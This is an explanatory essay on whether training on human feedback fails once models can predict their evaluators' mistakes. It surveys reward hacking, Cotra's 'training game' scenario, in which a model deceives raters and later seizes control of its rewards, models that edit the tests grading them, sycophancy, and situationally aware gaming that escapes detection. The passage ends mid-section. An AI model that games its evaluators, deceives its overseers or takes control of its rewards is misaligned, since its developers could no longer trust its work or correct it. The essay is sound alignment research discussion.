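# Does training on human feedback fail once a model can predict its evaluators?

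## How training on human approval works and where it can go wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its outputs. People compare several outputs and say which they prefer, and an algorithm adjusts the model to produce more of what they preferred. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that the method could teach game-playing programs and simulated robots with between fifteen minutes and five hours of human time. In 2022, OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3, which continued whatever text it received, into the instruction-following InstructGPT. The method suits tasks where people recognize good work more easily than they can define it, such as a backflip or a helpful answer. Its weakness is that it rewards what people approve of, which is usually, but not always, the work they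 wanted.

### The procedure

A language model is first trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in web pages, books and code. This stage, called pretraining, often uses 5 to 50 trillion tokens, according to Nathan Lambert in *Lecture 1* of his course on RLHF. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it may answer a question with more questions or an invented web page.

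*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, using a method that became the template for the field. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers themselves. The model learned to imitate these on about 13,000 prompts. For each of 33,000 prompts, a contractor then ranked between four and nine of the model's responses. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, each with one response ranked above the other. In this role the contractors were raters, people whose judgments of a model's outputs are used to train it.

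Raters are too slow and too expensive to judge every output that reinforcement learning needs. So the developers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the raters' preferences and stand in for them. It takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, r. The difference between two such numbers gives the predicted chance that a rater prefers one response to the other:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

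If the two scores are equal, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 50 percent. If A scores one point higher, it is 73 percent, and with a three-point lead it is 95 percent. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the raters' actual choices. Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming that a rater answers at random 10 percent of the time, which caps the predicted chance at 95 percent however much higher one option scores. This allowance covers only random mistakes. If raters repeatedly make the same mistake, the reward model learns it as a preference.

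In the last step, the model being trained, which researchers call the policy, writes responses to another 31,000 prompts. The reward model scores each response, and no human reads them for training. The algorithm then makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers can collect new comparisons of the improved policy's responses and repeat the process.

One more term keeps the policy from running off after the score. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of RLHF to language models, already included it, and InstructGPT kept it. The policy maximizes, on average over prompts x and responses y,

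r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives response y, π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model would have given it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of that logarithm is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting model. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of the same course, derives the policy that maximizes the whole expression: each response keeps its original probability, multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled so that everything sums to one. It follows that a trick which the starting model would produce a thousand times less often than an honest answer needs a reward advantage of about 6.9β before the two become equally likely. Outlandish tricks therefore need a very large reward. A mild one, such as agreeing with the user, is common in ordinary text to begin with,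 and the penalty does little against it.

The procedure worked well by the measures Ouyang and colleagues used. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many. On tasks where the answer should contain only what the prompt supplied, InstructGPT models made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. But Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that their training fitted the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and that the contractors were guessing at what the customers who wrote the prompts had meant.

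### The robot hand

A model trained on human approval can learn to look successful without doing its task. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a well-known example, in which a simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object. A person watched pairs of short clips and picked the one that came closer to a grasp. The policy started out moving at random and learned to place its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be grasping the object when it wasn't.

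No component of the system malfunctioned here. The rater gave an honest opinion of the picture, the reward model learned to predict that opinion, and the policy learned to get a favorable one. More comparisons of the same kind would not have helped, since the rater would have made the same choice each time. The thick white lines that OpenAI added to the scene did help, because they made depth easier for the rater to judge.

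A second failure from the same project looks similar but has a different cause. DeepMind (2017), whose researchers had worked on the method with OpenAI, reported that when human feedback stopped early in training, the policy kept exploring and reached situations no rater had judged. The reward model overestimated the reward for some of them. In one game, the policy learned to hit the ball back and forth forever rather than win or lose a point. No rater had asked for this behavior, and the reward model had predicted the raters' preferences incorrectly. Christiano and colleagues found that a steady supply of new comparisons kept the policy from exploiting such errors.

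The term "reward hacking" covers both exploiting a reward model's errors about what raters would approve and exploiting the raters' own errors, and experiments do not always separate the two. New human judgments correct the reward model's errors but not the raters' own. The raters' errors are the harder problem because predicting the raters more accurately also means reproducing their mistakes more accurately.

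### Raters and automated graders

By 2026, a large part of this training uses automated graders, meaning any automatic processes that score outputs, instead of human raters. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) distinguishes trained reward models from two newer sources of reward, rule-based checks and model judges. Rule-based checks compare a final answer with a known one. Model judges are language models instructed to assess an output, and they are used for tasks with too many correct answers for a rule to list, such as mathematical proofs. For computer code, the usual check is a unit test, a small program that runs the code and examines the result.

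Developers choose among these sources of feedback largely by what the task allows. For the language model Mellum 2, every training prompt had an unambiguous programmatic check, and the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives this as the reason for omitting RLHF, which would have added the noise of a reward model. Other tasks call for a mixture. In *CogEvol* (2026), where a model generates presentation slides, 40 percent of the score comes from fixed rules for problems such as colliding elements and overflowing tables, and 60 percent comes from a model judge that looks at the rendered slide. Price also matters. Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, puts a human preference judgment at one to ten dollars or more and a model's at under a cent, but he adds that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5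 lists preference data used in reinforcement learning, a phrase that covers both human and AI judgments.

Much of the recent evidence on models that exploit their evaluators (raters and graders) therefore comes from graders and applies only partly to raters. A unit test makes the same mistake every time, so a policy that finds a flaw in it can exploit the flaw without risk. Human raters are less consistent; Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time. Lambert reports a rule of thumb that human judgments are noisy but not very biased, while AI judgments are consistent but biased. Nobody presents this as a measurement, but if it holds, a model judge's errors are easier to learn than a person's. A policy that writes and runs code can sometimes also edit the tests that grade it, an exploit catalogued in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang,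 Tian and colleagues, 2026), but it cannot edit a human rater's judgment in this way.

The training also differs. Lambert notes that the recipes for GLM-5 and for the Kimi models from K2 to K3 omit the KL penalty. The developers of GLM-5 removed it so that reinforcement learning would improve the model faster. Lambert thinks checkable rewards are much less prone than reward models to over-optimization, in which training raises the score past the point where quality starts to fall. Wang and colleagues are less optimistic because a check on the final answer ignores how the model reached it, so a lucky guess with invented reasoning earns as much as a real solution. An experiment with graders can therefore show that reinforcement learning exploits an available error, but it mostly leaves open how many errors human raters make and how easily a model can detect them.

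### Errors, predictions and actions

The argument that approval training breaks down as models improve depends on three claims: raters make errors, a model can predict those errors, and training makes the model act on its predictions. People often wrongly assume that each claim implies the next.

The claim that raters err is the least controversial, although what counts as an error depends on the rater's role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. A rater may extend the designers' judgment to cases they have no time for, and then an error is any departure from what the designers would have said. A rater may supply evidence about some fact, and then an error is a judgment that doesn't match the fact. Or raters may have authority, as a representative sample of the public, to settle how a system should behave, and then there may be no outside standard for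 judging them wrong. The robot hand is a clear case because the fact was never in dispute, but raters who disagree about whether a chatbot's answer was too blunt need not be mistaken. Even where raters are clearly wrong, the argument works only if their errors follow a pattern, since nobody can predict random errors.

A reward model is trained to predict raters' judgments, including their errors. Ouyang and colleagues tested theirs on raters whose judgments it had never seen, and it picked the preferred response 69.6 percent of the time, not far below the rate at which raters agreed with each other. That figure does not separate errors from sound judgments, and it measures the reward model, while the argument is about the policy. The policy might have only general knowledge of readers, such as that they like a confident tone. Or it might have what researchers call situational awareness, meaning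 knowledge that it is a model, how its developers train it, and who judges its outputs. With that knowledge, it could in principle predict that a contractor with a few minutes per answer will not check the arithmetic in an appendix.

A model that can predict its evaluators' mistakes might still get the arithmetic right, just as an accountant who knows which invoices the auditor never opens might still be honest. Whether the model learns to exploit those mistakes depends on what reinforcement learning strengthens and on whether the policy ever tries the exploit during training, since training can't strengthen behavior that never occurs. Gaming, which means gaining approval through an evaluator's mistake instead of by doing the task, also does not by itself show that a model understands its evaluators. The policy that controlled the robot hand had no pretraining on text and no evident knowledge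 of cameras or people. It came to exploit the rater's mistake by trial and error, without anything one would call predicting it.

### What "sudden" can mean

The claim that training on human feedback goes wrong once models pass some point implies that the failure is sudden, and "sudden" can mean at least three things here.

Within a single training run, a policy may behave well for thousands of updates, then find an exploit by chance and soon use it nearly everywhere. This sudden change can happen in a weak model, and a developer who watches the run has a fair chance of noticing it.

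Suddenness in capability can be seen only by comparing different fully trained models. Gaming would be rare in models up to some level of ability and the norm in models just above it. This kind of suddenness matters most for the argument about predicting evaluators. It is also the most worrying for developers, because good results from every earlier model would then be poor evidence about the next.

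Harm can also appear suddenly without a sudden change in the model. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model extremely sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy. When one user claimed to be both a god and a prophet, it replied with admiration. Users saw the change in a single release, whether it had developed gradually or suddenly in training. Wang and colleagues point out that a shortcut that looks harmless in a controlled test can cause a large failure once the model does complex work in the world. Damage can rise abruptly even when gaming increases smoothly, so an unexpected incident is weak evidence by itself about whether the model's behaviour had a threshold.

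### The question

According to the threshold argument, training on human feedback fails once a model can predict its evaluators well enough, including their mistakes. Satisfying the evaluators then earns more reward than doing the task, so training shifts the model from doing the task to satisfying them. One reply is that this pressure exists but grows gradually, so developers see its effects early and can respond. Another is that training on approval need not produce a model that aims at approval, however well the model could predict it. How serious the problem would be depends on how far the model shifts. It might still do the task except where it expects the evaluator to err, which developers could tolerate to some extent. Or it might stop using the task as its guide on every input and produce whatever the evaluator will approve. Its good behaviour would then last only as long as its evaluators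 could tell good behaviour from bad.

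## The argument that a model able to predict its raters will stop doing the task

The most detailed case for the threshold argument is Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022). Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, imagines a company, Magma, training a model, Alex, to do scientific research using an ordinary computer. Alex first learns to predict text, video and other data, then to imitate people working at their computers. Magma then applies reinforcement learning on tasks ranging from mathematics puzzles to business advice. People's judgments are central to the reward, although raters defer to an automatic score for some tasks, such as the points in a game. Magma's method is much like the RLHF developers already used, but applied to harder and more varied work.

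Cotra's story assumes that Magma builds the most powerful model it can without pausing, that training produces a model able to advance science on its own, and that Magma takes only basic and obvious safety measures. She asks what would happen if companies were this careless. She does not predict that they will be, and she is not confident in her answer even under these assumptions.

### Why honesty can at best tie

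The argument starts with situational awareness, which Cotra treats as a matter of degree. A character in a video game has none. GPT-3 had superficial and inconsistent knowledge of what it was. A dog can work out that stealing food is safer when nobody is looking, and schoolchildren understand a fair amount about how their teachers grade. She expects Alex to have more situational awareness than any of these, and to understand its raters at least as well as a college student understands how a professor's politics affect essay grades.

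Her reasons depend mostly on how Magma would train and use Alex, and little on Alex's powers of deduction. Human feedback carries information about what raters look for and what they miss. Magma would want Alex to know that it is an AI model, and would teach it so. Magma would also want Alex to do machine-learning research, which includes designing reward signals and the web pages on which raters enter their scores. Hiding all this from Alex would make it much less commercially valuable.

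The next premise is that raters make systematic errors. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have earned more reward by concealing or softening the evidence that the earth goes around the sun. Cotra thinks it would be very surprising if Magma's own raters had no comparable blind spots. Raters can also be swayed by manner. Alex could appear more hardworking or more politically congenial than it is, much as a barista earns more in tips by acting more charming. And people give too little weight to some kinds of harm, such as the delayed harm from a quick fix, rare disasters, and damage spread thinly over many people. Raters might notice that Alex had improved the daily efficiency of Magma's supply chain but miss that it had also made the supply chain more fragile in a rare shortage.

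These examples require very different amounts of prediction. To deceive the Church about astronomy, Alex has to know something its raters don't and foresee how they would react to it. Being charming takes only a general sense of what people like, and a model could learn it by trial and error without knowing it was in training.

From these premises Cotra compares two ways of behaving. One is straightforward honesty and obedience. The other she calls playing the training game, which means doing whatever earns the most reward, knowingly against the trainers' intent where the two conflict. Where raters judge correctly, both earn the same. Where raters err and Alex can predict the error, playing the training game earns more. Over the whole of training, then,

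advantage of playing the training game = (share of tasks with an error Alex can predict and exploit) × (average extra reward on those tasks)

Neither factor can be negative, so honesty can at best tie with deceit. It ties only if training contains no situation in which Alex could realize that deceit would earn more reward. Even then, the rewards would not favor honesty, and Cotra suspects that Alex would still play the training game, though she does not defend that suspicion.

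The formula leaves out some disadvantages of deceit. If Alex misjudges a rater and the rater catches the deceit, the extra reward on that task is negative, so the argument needs a model that predicts raters well enough to know when not to deceive them. A KL penalty, where developers use one, can also outweigh the small gain from an unusual trick, though Cotra's Alex maximizes reward alone. The formula compares only the rewards the two policies would get. Cotra says in a footnote that this is all she means by an incentive, and that whether training would find the higher-reward behavior is a further question, though she believes it would.

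### How much changes, and how fast

Cotra claims that a capable Alex stops trying to do the task and instead tries to produce what the evaluator will approve. It does this on every input, working out what will earn reward and looking for chances to earn more by deceit, rather than being honest with occasional lapses.

Yet in the laboratory, as she describes it, Alex performs well on all its tasks, passes every safety test, and lies or manipulates where that raises its reward. An observer would see selective gaming, meaning that the model does the task except on inputs where it expects the evaluator to err. Counting bad outputs would therefore not distinguish Alex from a mostly honest model with a few bad habits. The two should behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, where the model with bad habits would exploit errors similar to those it was rewarded for exploiting in training, while Alex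 would exploit any error it could predict.

In the comments on the essay, a reader objected that a trained model need not aim at reward. Cotra answered that her claim is about behavior. She is agnostic about whether Alex would value reward for its own sake or have a complicated mixture of other motives, since many psychologies could lead a model to play the training game.

She is less definite about how quickly this would happen. In the essay, she expects models to respond to incentives more like people do once their understanding grows from that of a small animal to that of a smart human, just as their reasoning and planning will improve. That could take many generations of models. In the *Appendices* to the essay on the blog Cold Takes, she suggests that Alex might adopt the policy of maximizing reward "nearly immediately" when reinforcement learning begins, because it will have read so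 much about reward in pretraining. In the discussion, she says the pressure would start around when a model can reason about pursuing reward directly, and thinks any single clear objective would probably form later.

These remarks are consistent, because the change can be fast within one training run and slow from one model to the next. But none of them includes a level of ability below which gaming is rare and above which it is normal. Cotra's argument gives much stronger reason to expect gaming to become more common as ability grows than to expect a narrow threshold.

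### Better raters

The obvious remedy is to correct the raters, which worked for the robot hand. Cotra's appendices consider a more ambitious version, in which better-informed people grade how Alex treats less-informed ones. Sixth-graders would judge whether Alex was honest with third-graders, ninth-graders would judge how it treated the sixth-graders, and so on. Alex might learn from this that someone wiser is always checking, and decide to be honest with everybody.

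She answers that Alex would know Magma can only hire the best raters who exist, and could always behave as though those people were watching. It would stop telling the lies they would catch but keep telling the others. Even the best raters can also punish true answers, as the brightest scholars of the medieval Church would have punished Alex for correct astronomy.

Cotra gives similar answers to other proposals. Magma could require Alex to justify its claims, which would work well in mathematics and physics, where proofs and demonstrations settle claims easily, but in economics or policy a persuasive argument can still be wrong. Magma could recruit raters with many different biases in the hope that these cancel out, but some manipulative tactics, such as flattery, work on nearly everyone. Or it could stage opportunities to cheat and punish Alex for taking them. She grants that fear of a trap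 would deter some cheating, even cheating that would have succeeded. But Alex might discover a software flaw using knowledge that no engineer at Magma has, and could then be fairly sure nobody had planted it.

So no feasible improvement in raters guarantees a tie, but the advantage may not stay large. Each correction removes some tasks on which deceit helps or makes deceit riskier, and both effects shrink the product in the formula above.

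### Could honesty win while earning less?

Some researchers think honesty is more natural for a network to learn, since a liar has to maintain one account of the world for itself and another for its audience. Cotra concedes in her appendices that this could outweigh gaming's advantage if gaming earned only slightly more reward than honesty. She doubts that it would in practice, because she expects honesty to earn significantly less.

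Cotra's case rests on two claims. The first, that honesty can at best match dishonesty in reward, follows from her premises with very little further assumption. The second, that honesty loses by a wide margin, depends on her estimate of how often raters err and how much reward a model gains from their errors. One commenter on her essay questioned this estimate, arguing that training would push a model only very weakly toward seeking reward itself if it already had reliable ways of pleasing people. Cotra replied that in basically every complex training episode, a model could do a little better by thinking explicitly about the reward and being slightly less than forthright. She offered no measurement, and by her own account the models of 2022 lacked the creativity and awareness to show the behavior.

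Alex might also learn honesty early in training. Most children learn not to steal while adults can still easily catch them, and most go on to avoid theft even when they could get away with it. Alex might similarly learn an aversion to clever tricks while it is too clumsy to hide them. Cotra replies that Alex could just as easily come to value something else that went with early success, such as curiosity, and that an aversion to tricks would have to survive consistent and significant rewards for deception. She also doubts that Alex would start out like a child, since it would begin reinforcement learning with everything it had learned in pretraining.

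She describes evidence that would change her mind. Researchers would show that a model has some ability, such as recognizing red, and reward it for approaching red objects. They would correctly predict that the model would do something else, perhaps approach purple objects. Many such successes, in different domains, would show that people understand how training falls short of the best-rewarded behavior. This standard is demanding, and the test differs somewhat from the problem, because a model will approach something red by accident quite soon and earn its reward, while a subtle deception might never occur by accident during training.

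### The harm Cotra has in mind

Cotra does not think manipulation in the lab is the main danger. A model playing the training game might tell white lies, slant its answers to suit a rater's politics, and put extra effort into whatever is easiest to measure, much as students, consultants and politicians do with the people who judge them. If it never did more than this, she thinks the result would be bad but not necessarily an existential threat.

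She worries about how the strategy behind the manipulation would carry over to new conditions. Magma eventually releases many copies of Alex to do research outside the laboratory. The copies work much faster than people and soon change the world so much that Magma's staff can no longer follow the details, so staff reward broad results, such as rising profits. In the laboratory, doing good work was mostly the best way to earn reward. She argues that once the copies could take and defend control of the rewards, doing so would earn more than continuing to please anyone. If Magma caught an early attempt and punished it, Alex might learn to wait for a better opportunity.

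She extends the conclusion to models that care about something other than reward. A model that wanted to help people would still have had to flatter and mislead its raters to score as well as its rivals in training. It would behave in the laboratory just as a model with quite different aims would, so Magma could not tell from its behavior which kind it had. This step depends on the strong form of the earlier claim, because a helpful model could have survived training without manipulating anyone if honesty scored nearly as well as manipulation.

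### The best predictor of a rater predicts the rater's mistakes

Cotra's argument concerns the policy, while Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute makes a more general point about anything that learns from ratings. In point 20 of *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, he argues that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors," so a system that learns their feedback accurately will get a distorted description of what they prefer.

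It matters that a short rule can describe many of the raters' errors. Suppose raters reliably prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. A predictor that assumes raters always choose the right answer will mispredict every such comparison, perhaps thousands of them, and adding one short rule about confidence will correct them all. No short rule could do the same for random errors. The best explanation of the ratings is therefore partly a theory of human psychology, and it correctly predicts higher scores for answers that fool people.

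This applies most directly to the reward model. Yudkowsky assumes less than Cotra about what the policy does with the reward model's scores. In point 16 he denies that training on a reward makes a model pursue that reward. His example is human evolution, which selected for genetic fitness without making people explicitly pursue it. In point 20 he argues that if a system learned perfectly what human operators reward and maximized it perfectly, it would kill the operators, because deceiving or replacing them also produces high scores.

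He expects problems to appear more suddenly than Cotra does, with many of them absent at safe levels of ability and then arising at about the same time after a sharp gain. He supports this with the same evolutionary analogy, which is a single case. His prediction about timing also does not follow from point 20, because a predictor can learn the raters' errors one at a time.

### The diamond in the vault

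*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, gives an example in which a network learns to predict a person. The example doesn't assume that the network has goals or knows it is in training. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery too complicated for the owner to operate. The system considers many sequences of actions. For each one, a trained predictor generates the video that the vault's camera would record, and the system carries out the sequence whose video people would judge best. People would approve of the video from a sequence that stops a thief, but they would also approve of the video from one that lets the thief take the diamond and leaves the camera showing a picture of it.

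The predictor must in some sense represent the tampering, or it could not have predicted what the camera would show afterward. So the owner adds a reporter, a part of the network that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can train the reporter only on cases they can judge. They use a weak AI to run the vault, so that any tampering is obvious, and hope that the reporter will also answer correctly in harder cases.

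At least two kinds of reporter would pass this training. A direct translator takes what the predictor represents about the world and expresses it in human terms. If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. A human simulator uses only the video and the list of actions, and works out what a person who saw them would believe. The table shows where each reporter would say the diamond is.

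| Case | Where the diamond is | What a person concludes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: nothing goes wrong | In the vault | In the vault | In the vault | In the vault |
| Training: clumsy, visible tampering | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| Training: the person makes a mistake | Stolen | In the vault | Stolen (counts as an error) | In the vault (counts as correct) |
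| After training: tampering no person could detect | Stolen | In the vault | Stolen | In the vault |

If people never make mistakes in training, the two reporters earn identical scores, so the data cannot separate them. If people make any mistakes, the simulator scores higher because it copies them. Christiano, Cotra and Xu mostly set such mistakes aside, because a tie is already enough to worry them. The result resembles Cotra's claim that honesty can at best tie, but it needs much weaker assumptions. The simulator is one of the functions that fit the labels, and it has no plan or desire for approval.

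The example also shows how a failure can look sudden even though the network has not changed. A human simulator always predicts what a person would answer, so its answers are true as long as people would reach the truth themselves, and become false once the vault's plans are too sophisticated for them. An owner who saw only the answers might think the reporter had turned dishonest at that point.

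Christiano drew a related contrast in 2015 between reasoning about a person and reasoning as the person does. A system that reasons about a person treats the person's mistakes as facts to predict, while one that reasons as the person does tries to answer the person's question and, with better information, might reach an answer the person missed.

Whether a network learns the translator or the simulator may depend on which is simpler, since training tends to favor simpler solutions among those that fit equally well. The translator might be simpler because the predictor has already computed what happened and the translator only has to put that into words, whereas the simulator needs a model of how people draw conclusions. But if the predictor represents the world in terms that correspond poorly to human ones, the translation could be very long. It could also grow longer as the predictor improved,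 while people's reasoning stayed as complicated as before. And a network that had learned to predict human writing might already have much of what a simulator needs.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* show how hard it is to make training favor a reporter that translates the predictor's internal state over one that simulates a person. One proposed remedy rewards reporters whose answers are sensitive to changes in that state, on the assumption that a human simulator would ignore most of it. But a simulator can pass this test by using the state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations a person would consider possible. If simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating, a simulator that uses this trick is also simpler and faster than a translator.

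This argument does not show that the simulator is the likely outcome. Christiano, Cotra and Xu want training methods that work even in the worst case, so they reject a method if they can describe one plausible way it could fail, even an improbable one. They also represent both the predictor and the person as simple networks of probabilities, and say that real models will be messier. Their example does show that a model's correct answers to questions people can check do not establish how it will answer questions they can't.

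### Gaming that depends on detection

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) restates the argument for far more capable models trained with RLHF. It defines situationally aware reward hacking as behaving as intended most of the time and exploiting flaws in the reward only where the model predicts that nobody will notice. The model therefore has to predict whether anyone will catch the exploit, which is more specific than predicting that a rater will err.

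They list several forms it could take. A model might match its answers to a supervisor's stated views regardless of the truth, or tell only lies that existing tools for inspecting its internals would miss. It might also detect whether it is in a simulation and use this to judge which misbehavior its trainers would penalize.

The ability that such behavior requires was already improving when Ngo and colleagues wrote their paper. Earlier researchers had asked models about their own architecture and training, with inconclusive results. In a later version of the paper, Ngo and colleagues report that a March 2023 version of GPT-4 answered 85 percent of a set of such questions correctly without being shown examples. They treat the result as preliminary because they are concerned with models that use such knowledge unprompted when choosing what to do, and answering questions correctly is weaker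 evidence of that.

They expect early attempts at gaming to be crude and easy to detect. Developers would penalize these, and the penalties would teach the model which unwanted behaviors go unnoticed. If the number of detected cases then fell, supervisors would struggle to tell whether the model had improved or had become more subtle. So gaming could grow gradually and still give supervisors less and less warning.

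Ngo and colleagues also treat gaming and adopting a new goal as separate steps, while Cotra's phrase covers both. They assume that training is more likely to produce goals that are consistently correlated with reward. If raters reward false beliefs in the same way across many tasks, a model might learn the goal of being as convincing as possible, because pursuing it would have earned more reward than telling the truth. Rater errors confined to a few subjects would reinforce such a general goal less. Ngo and colleagues also allow that a model could learn several goals at once, some of them good, and that with luck the good ones would prevent serious misbehavior.

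### Why scale might bring deception

Jacob Steinhardt argued in a 2023 essay that deception could emerge as models grow. He defines deception as fooling the supervisor instead of doing the desired task, because this earns at least as much reward. This definition doesn't require intent, so a model could meet it without having hidden aims. The model only has to learn whatever improves its score, and to replace simple rules with more complicated ones when greater size and more data make these work better.

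He gives several reasons why deceptive rules might come to work better. Pretraining text contains plenty of politeness, truth and flattery, but little about how to fool a particular person, such as which sources that person will check. More ratings would teach a model more about its raters' blind spots. Longer conversations would let it adapt to an individual, whereas in a short exchange it can only use what works on the average person. A model that can act on the internet also has more ways to mislead. For example, if raters hold a false belief and reward cited evidence, it could plant that evidence on a web forum and then link to it.

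An example with numbers shows why serious deception might stay rare until models are good at it. Suppose raters score answers from 1 to 7. A good honest answer earns 6, a deception that succeeds earns 6.5, and one that the rater catches earns 1. If p is the chance of success, deception pays when

6.5p + 1(1 − p) > 6

which requires p to be above about 91 percent. A model that could fool raters 90 percent of the time would do better to be honest every time, and one that could fool them 92 percent of the time would do better to deceive every time. Steinhardt immediately qualifies this. Some questions are much easier to deceive people about than others, so a model would pass 91 percent on a few inputs first and on more as it improved. Deception would then spread from the easiest cases outward, perhaps quickly, without a single point at which the model changed.

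## The reply that language models already predict their readers, so the change is gradual

The threshold argument depends on models becoming able to predict their raters. One reply is that language models can do this, at least roughly, before any rater has judged them, because people write most text for other people. To predict how a cover letter continues, a model must learn what the applicant thinks an employer wants to read. To predict the comments under a forum post, it must estimate which readers will agree, which will object, and which will fall for a weak argument. This knowledge should grow gradually with more text and bigger networks, so there is no moment when raters, who are readers too, first become predictable. Even weak models trained on approval should exploit raters a little, and clumsily, so developers should be able to correct small faults long before they face large ones.

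This reply makes separate claims about what models know, how they behave, and what developers notice. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others. A model could understand its readers early but only start exploiting them later, or it could exploit them early without anyone noticing.

### What models learn about people from text

*Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) reports that even fairly simple models can infer sensitive traits of people from their Reddit comments. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) treats it as well established that language models can infer things about a text's author, but shows that they rely partly on stereotypes. In its tests, six frontier models misjudged authors' ages when the writing style was unusual for that age. These stereotypes usually work in ordinary text, where formal writing often does come from older people.

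These tests concern writers, while a rater mostly reads and may provide no information except a choice between two answers. It matters more whether a model represents the person it is addressing. Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026) studied this in *No Matter Who You Are*, using Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They compared the base model (the model as pretraining leaves it) with the version its developer trained further for conversation. With a tool that splits a network's internal activity into separate features, they identified the features that were more active when the text addressed somebody. Blocking these usually made the models worse at working out whom a speaker in a group conversation was talking to. The base and conversational versions were about equally good at that task, so the ability seems to come from pretraining.

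Some of this knowledge forms very early. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, examined 17 snapshots of the model OLMo 3 taken during pretraining. At each snapshot, they had the model write as a sycophantic character and as the opposite, and recorded the average difference in its internal activity between the two. Adding that difference to the model's activity while it wrote something else made the text more sycophantic. They did the same for evil, impolite and humorous characters.

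The method first worked about 0.22 percent of the way through pretraining, and the representations it found in very early snapshots could still steer the finished conversational model. The method needs a model that writes coherently, so the representations may form even earlier. They kept changing throughout pretraining, and the timing differed by trait, with humor barely measurable by the end. This piecemeal growth is what we would expect if the continuity reply is right. But a model that represents a sycophantic character may not be able to predict what a contractor will fail to check.

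### Sycophancy before any human feedback

The best-known early evidence on behavior comes from a 2022 experiment by Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist describes in *openai api base models are not sycophantic at any size* (2023). Each prompt introduced an invented user, such as Alice, a language-technology researcher who thinks her field is making remarkable progress. It ended with a question about whether the model agreed that most recent research in part of that field was on the wrong track. A model that ignored the introduction would agree with the user about half the time. Perez and colleagues found that agreement with the user rose sharply with model size and hardly depended on the amount of RLHF, and that large models agreed with the user even with no RLHF.

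This surprised nostalgebraist, because nothing in the prompt gives a text predictor reason to expect this particular assistant to flatter. The same kind of test gave a different result on OpenAI's base models. Davinci sided with the user 53.7 percent of the time and the newer davinci-002 53.5 percent. The rate did not increase with model size. Only some of the models OpenAI had trained further were clearly sycophantic. Perez suggested that a difference in scoring might explain the gap, but rescoring the answers his way changed little. One commenter thought the base models' behavior would depend heavily on their training text and the prompt, since people mostly agree on some websites and mostly argue on others.

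In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) repeated the opinion test on three openly published models at each stage of training. The table gives the percentage of answers that sided with the user, where 50 is neutral. The model learns to imitate the example answers in the third column, as InstructGPT did before anyone ranked its responses.

| Model | Base model | After training on example answers | After preference training | Final model |
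|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |

All three base models already leaned toward the user, and most of the later increase did not come from preference training. OLMo 3's largest jump came in a final stage of reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. Yang and colleagues also measured whether models abandon correct answers under pressure and whether they flatter people who ask for personal advice. Across the three tests and three models, preference training raised the score in four of nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

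These results support the continuity reply by showing that a fault people associate with human feedback can exist without it. If a model becomes sycophantic by imitating agreeable text, its sycophancy is not an early, mild case of exploiting raters, so it is weak evidence of how that exploitation would grow. However, Yang and colleagues note that other models wrote many of the example answers, and that those models had gone through preference training. Human approval may therefore have shaped the examples.

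Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that the term "sycophancy" covers two different behaviors. They ran 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions, with and without an added sentence such as "I think the answer is B." They measured both whether the model's answer changed and how far the sentence moved the odds it gave to the suggested answer. A model that is very sure of its answer may keep it even when the odds have moved a good deal, so counting only changed answers can make a confident model look independent.

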